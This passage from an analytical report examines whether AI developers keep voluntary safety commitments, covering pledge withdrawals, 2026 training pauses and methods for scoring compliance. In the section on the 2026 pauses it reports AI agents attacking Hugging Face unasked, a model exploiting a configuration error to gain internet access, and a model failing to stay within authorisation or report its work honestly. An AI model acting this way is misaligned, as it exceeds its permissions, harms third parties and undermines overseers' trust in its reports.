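Companies had also kept their earlier promises in ways that required little of them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the 2023 commitments, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most of them. For example, companies paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities, as promised, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Testing before release requires more of them because it takes time. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of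 GPT-4o in a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks. But they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so their voluntary promises may deserve little of the credit. OpenAI published a separate governance framework that year to show how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The Institute still found that the companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

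### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Failing to stop work on a dangerous model would be a more serious breach than late paperwork. Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

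In *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, Shapero (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic did not claim that the danger had passed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

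A company with an assurance problem and a company that never meant to pause would both say this. Alternatively, Anthropic's managers may have cared mainly about the public and feared that a pause would only let a less careful developer take the lead.

The three readings imply different next steps for the company. A company that needed assurance would offer to slow down if its rivals did, and would try to make everyone's progress visible. A company looking for an excuse would choose a condition that nobody could meet. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, described the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

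The blog's point about the condition is reasonable. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be only 33%. A promise to slow down once the two or three closest rivals did would be much more likely to take effect, so it would be better evidence that Anthropic meant it. But a company that really feared being overtaken might also insist that every rival slow down, because any rival left out could take the lead.

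Anthropic did hold back a model around the time it dropped the promise. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei wrote that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic dropped the rule but still chose to delay. Without the rule, though, outsiders can no longer predict when it will stop, or accuse it of a breach if it does not.

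Withdrawing the promise also hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that walking back a promise harms a company even if it had a strong reason to do so, and noted that almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning its core safety promise. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0. Its competitors' behavior probably limited the harm, because a customer who objected to Anthropic's change would have had trouble finding a stricter supplier among them. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, and graded no company above a C-plus.

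### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
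| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

The August pause followed the discovery of security risks in Astra, then OpenAI's next model (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). OpenAI had said that month that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, not only before release, so stopping until the controls were stronger was close to what OpenAI had promised to do.

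On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, cut off their internet access, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new restrictions. The Straits Times reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted at most eleven days.

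OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's customers therefore got an upgrade between 17 and 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended date in October.

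OpenAI stopped while Anthropic and Google carried on. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have kept going while its rivals did, and one with an assurance problem would have waited for them to stop too, so OpenAI seems to have had neither problem for pauses of this length. This is the case, in the earlier example of a company that learns about its own risk, where the expected loss is so large that the company is better off complying whatever the others do.

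OpenAI had several reasons to stop for a while even if its managers cared nothing about catastrophe, though they may have cared about that too. Agents that break into other companies' computers expose OpenAI to lawsuits and drive away business customers, and it has had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product. OpenAI also had new legal duties to consider, and its staff and the press were watching.

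The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop when its own systems are out of control, but weak evidence of what it will do about a risk that falls mainly on others. Suppose a model stayed under control but gave slightly too much help to people who wanted to make a biological weapon. OpenAI would have to decide whether to hold the model back without the pressure of a break-in, angry customers or perhaps even publicity. If it did hold the model back, that would be much stronger evidence that its framework constrains its decisions.

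Outsiders also hear mostly about the pauses companies choose to announce. If a company considered a pause and decided against it, the public would probably never know, so a list of pauses cannot serve as a record of compliance.

#### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's delay comes closer to a test, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the announcement as the second part of his September essay on pacing. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.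 It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Google did not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had said in February that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly, but it was now delaying even though at least one competitor was doing so.

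The two may be consistent because a six-week delay gives up much less than an open-ended pause, so Anthropic could accept it without any assurance from Google. New information had also changed what Anthropic thought it stood to lose, if Amodei believed what he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he had become convinced to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

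Tech Trenches argues, more cynically, that the delay was good publicity and required little sacrifice. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Outsiders had never seen the original date for the training run and will not see the run start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Its current products arrived on schedule, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

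The blog also reports that Anthropic had first disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, which counts against the blog's explanation that the company wanted publicity. The disclosure appeared among the risks to investors, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. A company that wanted only publicity probably wouldn't have announced the delay there first, and a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so the delay was probably real. The publicity motive explains the timing of the essay better than it explains the decision to wait.

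A commercial motive for the delay is harder to dismiss. Protecting the weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property, since a thief who copied them could use the model without paying to train it. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay. If security took up most of the six weeks, Anthropic would have had good reason to wait even if it cared only about profit. An outside evaluator could check how much of the time went to alignment, which benefits other people more.

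Anthropic's other measure allows a better test. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, although safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. If Anthropic trained such a model every ten weeks, its capability researchers would be without the newest one for a fifth of the time, though they could still use its predecessor.

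Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone and says it would wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to as well. That pattern would result from either an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains if a law binds them all. A company in Deadlock would have no reason to ask for a law that also bound it.

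A law that binds a company may hurt its competitors more. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules of this kind let large incumbents, which can afford many lawyers, write the rules and shut newcomers out. But a rule that applied only to frontier companies would not bind a small newcomer until it reached the frontier. It would bind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from the beginning, and whichever of them benefited most from using its own models in research would lose most. METR estimated that AI was already responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so the company would give up a real benefit.

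It is unclear how strictly Anthropic observes the 14 days, because the company itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and much work is useful for both. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also noted that Amodei had published his first call to slow down while METR was still assessing how much the company had sped up. A six-week delay may offset only part of that acceleration.

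### Promises that depend on rivals

If companies really have an assurance problem, a promise with a condition attached may be more honest than an absolute one, because they will actually keep it. OpenAI added such a condition to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it would first:

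- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause quickly drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its weakness is that a single careless rival can trigger it. If each of five rivals had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be 41%. The least careful developer could then lead the most careful one to loosen its standards, and if several companies had similar clauses, one adjustment might trigger another.

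But the clause could also discourage a careless release, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game. A rival can hope to win customers who find OpenAI's safeguards annoying, but it has less to gain if it expects OpenAI to loosen them in response.

Another reason for the clause is unrelated to competition. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help prevents less harm than before but still inconveniences its customers. The third condition fits this argument well, because it would be met if the rival's release had already made most of the harm possible.

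A company that just wanted an excuse would probably have written something vaguer and left out the duty to announce an adjustment. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met all four conditions. The best evidence of its motives would be what it did if the rival later added safeguards. If OpenAI then promptly restored its own, it probably had an assurance problem, but if it left them weakened, the rival's conduct was a pretext.

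#### Amodei's three steps

OpenAI's clause lets it do less when a rival does less. Amodei's plan of September 2026 began with Anthropic doing more and asked others to follow. It had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps to its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
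3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, letting evaluators in, but not to the other two. This matches what a company risks by acting alone. Letting evaluators in may lead to leaks and embarrassing findings, but the company loses little to rivals that don't do the same, and it may gain some trust. If it limits its own progress while rivals continue, it may lose its lead.

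Refusing to take the second step alone is equally consistent with an assurance problem and a motivation problem. The first step is better evidence of which problem it is, because Amodei presented it as the way to verify any later promise to slow down. A company that planned to sign a pacing agreement and then race in secret would not want evaluators inside the company. It might still accept them if it could control what they published, and Anthropic did redact most of the evidence behind METR's findings in November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

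Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised almost immediately to match the first step. He wrote that committing to independent evaluators with such access was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit the danger of customers misusing a model, but not of models escaping during testing, as OpenAI's had.

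In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can give a company a reason to match a rival even without an agreement. This competition would also explain why companies match each other's announcements faster than their conduct, since job applicants hear about the announcements first.

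OpenAI's conduct since then has been mixed. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the arrangement fulfilled the White House Accord, which is less demanding, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

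Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators by the end of November. If OpenAI had only been waiting for a rival to go first, that should have been enough for it to match Anthropic fully. It did so only partially, which suggests that it had another reason for reluctance, such as fear of leaks or of what the evaluators would find. OpenAI may also just need more time, since it called these agreements a first phase. If it still gives evaluators narrower access than Anthropic does a year from now, lack of time will no longer be a good explanation.

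## Measuring compliance

Compliance is the degree to which a company's conduct matches what it agreed or promised. Measuring it requires deciding what would count as compliance before looking at the conduct. Sam Altman, for example, promised to give evaluators the same access as Anthropic, but did not list what that access would include. OpenAI and its critics can therefore agree on every fact about the company's November agreements and still disagree about whether it kept its word.

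A company complies with a common evaluation protocol by following the method, and with a voluntary pledge by doing what it promised. Compliance with a pledge is usually harder to check because pledges are vaguer and outsiders cannot see much of the conduct involved.

### Following a method

Completeness is the easiest thing to check in a developer's report. If the protocol requires 20 details about a test and the report contains 15 of them, the report is 75% complete.

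A complete report should also let another team repeat the test and get about the same result. Suppose a developer asks its model 200 questions, drawn at random from a large pool, and the model gets 40% right. A second team then draws its own 200 questions from the same pool. Even if both teams follow the method, chance could easily put their results up to 10 points apart. A result of 47% would therefore count as reproducing the first, while 60% would probably mean that one team departed from the method or that the report left out something important.

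Finally, evaluators who apply the same protocol to the same models should reach the same verdicts. The raw rate of agreement can mislead here. Suppose two evaluators examine 20 models and each flags one as dangerous, but not the same one. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, although they disagree about every model that either of them considers dangerous. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

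kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Two evaluators who each flagged one model in 20 at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. The observed agreement here is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Agreement between evaluators is also weaker evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, used Anthropic's Claude to help code 710 entries and two other Claude models to recode a sample of 50. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement between people who work separately.

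### What three developers reported

Developers have not yet adopted a common protocol for evaluating dangerous capabilities, so the closest thing to a compliance study compares their reports with a proposed standard. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published the standard, STREAM, in 2025. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

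STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which ask a developer to report:

- which threat the test concerns, what results would rule the danger in or out, and an example question
- how many questions there were, of what type, and how the developer graded the answers
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how it drew out the model's abilities
- the scores, with margins of error and the number of runs
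- how people did on the same test, or why that comparison would not make sense
- what it concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how long it had to interpret the results before release

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so not all apply to every test. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. They then resolved disagreements with a third author and invited the companies to object.

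In the study's overall count, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. But no company's report came close to meeting 16 for a single test. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's.

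Many of the gaps would have been easy to fill. For a test of practical virology, Google reported margins of error but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have reported both, which suggests that the gaps came more from the lack of a shared checklist than from the lack of a reason to be open.

Google's report left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When the researchers added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is rough. Google may not have thought to include the human scores, but they were the figures most likely to worry a reader.

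None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the developer elicited the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion. Companies may have feared helping attackers, revealing trade secrets or letting test questions leak into training data. They could have addressed most of these concerns by publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed and having an outsider review the rest and confirm that the test was sound. STREAM counts such a confirmation as meeting the criterion. The missing account of elicitation matters most, because without it a reader cannot tell a thorough test from a weak one.

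The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so they did not breach it, and the figures are better read as a baseline. A much higher count on later reports would show that developers had moved towards the standard, at least on paper. The baseline is probably higher than the industry average, since the researchers chose three of the most detailed reports they could find.

#### Why a complete report can describe a poor test

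OpenAI's virology result shows the limits of complete reporting. Its report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, and stated that the models had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o1 got 35% while o3 got 44%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling and could no longer reflect the improvement.

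Even if OpenAI had met every STREAM criterion for the easier test, the models would have scored the same. A second team repeating the test would again have got about 59% for both models, and any number of evaluators would have agreed with that result. Completeness, reproducibility and agreement measure whether people followed a method, not whether the method can detect the danger, though a complete report helps an expert notice when it can't. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not departed from an accepted method.

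### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

A pledge seldom comes with a method, so researchers have to turn its wording into something they can check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for the eight commitments of 2023:

1. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and access only for staff who need it.
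2. They collected what the 16 signatories had published about their own conduct by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports.
3. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not or if no such document turned up.
4. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

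The two researchers agreed on three quarters of the scores, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But about half of the final scores were 1, and two people giving 1s at random half the time would agree on about half the scores. If each researcher gave 1s about that often, kappa was roughly 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' ambiguous wording. If two researchers using the same text and documents disagree this often, companies can easily disagree about what they promised.

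OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53%, but Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the published version.

The averages varied much more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What affects the score |
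|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that make no images or audio pass automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 report capabilities, but few report safety tests |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Very vague wording, such as "protecting children" |
| Sharing information | 53% | Every company gets a point for joining a government consortium |
| Testing before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
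| Helping with large social problems | 35% | No company met the indicator on public understanding of AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies score zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Companies have security reasons to disclose little |

The two figures for model weights differ because the study is inconsistent about Palantir. The text lists it among the companies that scored zero, but the detailed results give it full marks. Changing its score on the three indicators from zero to full marks raises the 16-company average for model weights from 17% to 23%, and the overall average by less than one point.

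The scores also depend on how the commitments are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators, while the other commitments have between two and four, so it counts for more in the overall score. If every commitment counts equally, the average falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

Some points required little or no action. A company that made no images or audio still got all four points for marking them, as many as Apple got in total. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

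Some signatories may have had nothing to comply with. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Read literally, the July text imposed no obligations on a company whose models stayed behind the frontier. Scoring such a company's existing model measures how the company behaved, but not whether it kept a promise.

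#### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership earned one of the 30 available points, because the Forum counted as a place to share information about risks, but that accounts for only 3.3 of the 33 percentage points between the two groups.

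A more likely reason is that the commitments suited these companies. The White House negotiated them with leading developers, then had eight more companies sign nearly the same text. Wang and colleagues note that securing model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly does not develop models. The Forum's members also have large safety and legal teams to do the work and write the documents that earn points.

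Company size doesn't fully explain the gap between Forum members and the other companies. The gap was widest on rewards for outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, where Forum members averaged 75% and the others 10%. Apple, IBM and Nvidia could easily afford such rewards, but all three scored zero.

The Forum may also have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. But all six members were among the first seven companies to sign the pledge, so the Forum's effect is hard to separate from whatever made these companies sign early. The only early signatory outside the Forum, Inflection, scored 37%, about the same as most of the later ones. Its score may reflect a lack of staff rather than its absence from the Forum, since Microsoft had hired away its chief executive and much of its workforce in March 2024.

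Amazon and Meta offer a better test because they joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after they signed the pledge. Researchers could score their documents from before and after that date. If the scores rose faster than the founders' did, that would be evidence that membership helped. By the end of 2024 both companies still scored 67%, below all four founders. The gap could exist because the Forum helps its members gradually or because the most motivated companies founded it.

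### When silence looks like a breach

Wang and colleagues could credit a company only for what it had published. Suppose company A does 90% of what it promised but publishes evidence for only half of that. It scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Company B does 60% of what it promised and publishes evidence for 90% of that, so it scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. B ranks higher, although A kept more of its promises.

The error can also make conduct appear to change when only disclosure has changed. If company A published evidence for three-quarters of what it did, its score would rise from 45% to 67.5%. Something like this happened with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 items of information about their models. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to prepare reports about themselves. Each developer revealed new information on an average of 16 items, according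 to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). A compliance score that used those reports could have risen even though the companies had only described what they already did.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 the following year. Some of the fall came from new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. If so, the share of good conduct that goes undisclosed varies between companies and over time, so no single correction will fix the scores.

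Scores can also be too high. Suppose documents make 10% of a company's broken promises sound fulfilled, and researchers wrongly give credit for them. Company A then gains one point and company B gains four, because B has broken more promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that researchers who take documents at face value may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate those that write well but do not follow through.

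A legal duty does not necessarily make such documents more informative. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 pages on Hugging Face that mention the European Union's AI law. In 1,128 (81%), the mention was mostly a short statement about who was responsible for complying, with no account of how they did so.

The likely size of the disclosure error depends on the promise. Companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, so a score of 17% may be far too low. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so if eight companies have no visible scheme for their AI models, they probably have no effective one.

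This error doesn't affect the scores for public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. The average score was 64%, and the order of the companies changed. Anthropic got full marks, while OpenAI got 71%, less than Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations.

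An outside auditor could confidentially check a sample of the promises that companies have reason to keep quiet about. Suppose a company has public evidence for 15 of 30 indicators, and an auditor picks five of the other 15 at random. If the company has met three of the five, it has met at least 18 indicators, and the best estimate is 15 + (3/5 × 15) = 24, or 80%. The auditor would publish only the count, so attackers would learn nothing useful. The auditor would also have to check some of the 15 documented indicators, in case the documents were wrong. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House Accord could do this, but the Accord does not require anyone to publish the result.

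### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to fill the gaps in public documents by surveying companies. For its latest AI Safety Index (July 2026), it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators until 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

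Four of the nine companies also appear in the White House study:

| Company | Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

The order is nearly the same, but the index does not show that compliance fell, because its experts graded the companies against their own idea of good practice, which is stricter than anything the companies promised in 2023. A company could keep every promise and still get a D if it had promised too little. The similar order also does not independently confirm the earlier ranking, because both studies relied mainly on what companies had published, and the Institute had to assume that official reports were true.

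The survey revealed facts that companies had no reason to advertise. OpenAI, for instance, answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. But only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Mistral AI, which came last in the index, did not reply. It later objected that the index does not suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection may be fair to raise about its overall grade, but it is a weak response to the indicator on the Seoul commitments, because Mistral signed them and two years later had still not published a safety framework.

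Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not published one either. The index describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's description came from its own survey answer. A company that answered more modestly would look worse, and a company with an undemanding framework could truthfully report that it had finished implementing it. The experts graded Meta's framework lower than OpenAI's, though Meta appears further along in implementing its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes companies more generally for defining what safety means, judging whether they have met their own standard and interpreting the results.

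Even a simple count requires judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reported that twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories, or 60%, had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having published nothing. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Counting those two would raise compliance to 70%.

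The promise can also change while researchers are measuring it. If a company weakens its framework and researchers compare its conduct with the new text, they will miss some breaches of the old one. After February 2026, for example, Anthropic could no longer break its promise to pause because it had withdrawn that promise. A fair record would therefore use the wording in force when the company acted, and separately list each promise the company had since weakened or dropped. Somebody must keep old versions and look for unannounced changes to make this possible, as *Silent Revision* did.

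### Whether the pledge made a difference

A company can comply fully with a pledge that did not change its behavior. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. The effect of a pledge is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without signing. If one company does 80% of what it pledged but would have done 70% anyway, the pledge had an effect of 10 percentage points. If another does 50% but would have done only 20%, the effect was 30 percentage points. The pledge changed the second company's behavior more, even though that company has the worse compliance record.

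Wang and colleagues did not try to measure this. They suggested that the first signatories' practices may have suited the commitments better from the start, and recommended that companies report what they changed because they signed. Such reports would help, but companies would be tempted to credit the pledge with decisions they had already made.

An alternative is to score the same companies on the same indicators before and after they signed. But companies might have tested more even without the commitments, because after July 2023 models became more capable, governments set up testing institutes, and the European Union passed its AI law.

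Comparing signatories with other companies can remove such general trends. Suppose signatories' scores rise from 40% to 60% over two years, while those of similar companies that did not sign rise from 30% to 42%. The estimated effect of the pledge is the 20-point gain minus the 12-point gain, or 8 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. It is too high if companies sign because they already plan to improve, and too low if the others copy the signatories to keep up.

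There are also very few companies to compare. Scores in the White House study had a standard deviation of 19.5 points. With eight signatories and eight other companies, the groups' averages would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so an effect of 8 points would be too small to detect. Tracking changes within each company would reduce the noise, because one company's scores are likely to vary less over time than scores across the industry.

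The pledges of 2026 allow a finer comparison because different companies signed different ones. The White House Accord calls for an independent board committee to oversee safety controls, and the Paris declaration calls for ways to shut models down. Microsoft signed in Paris but not at the White House, while Google did the reverse. If pledges change what companies do, Microsoft should make more progress on shutdown mechanisms and Google on its board committee. A general increase in caution at either company would affect both practices, so it probably wouldn't explain this pattern by itself. The two companies could still differ for other reasons, so researchers would want to include Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI and as many others as they could.

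These comparisons all fail if companies behave well only when watched. Unannounced checks could detect that. An evaluator might buy access as an ordinary customer and test whether the safeguards match the company's description, or report a real flaw under an unfamiliar name and time the response. An auditor inside the company could randomly split 40 controls into two groups of 20, then check one group on an announced date and the other on an unannounced date. If 19 controls work on the announced date and 12 on the unannounced one, the company prepares for inspections, and a score based on announced visits is too high.

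### What a pattern of breaches can reveal

Two companies with the same compliance score may need different remedies, because one may have misunderstood its commitments while the other understood them but found them inconvenient. Which commitments a company breaks, and when, can help distinguish these cases.

| Cause | Where breaches would be most common | What would reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Vaguely worded promises, including cheap ones, even at careful companies | Clearer wording |
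| Inability | Promises that need scarce staff or money, mostly at small companies | Help, or more time |
| Unwillingness | Promises that cost sales or embarrass the company, especially near a launch or when nobody is checking | A penalty, or proof that rivals comply |

If proof that rivals comply is enough, the unwilling companies had an assurance problem. If only a penalty works, they had a motivation problem.

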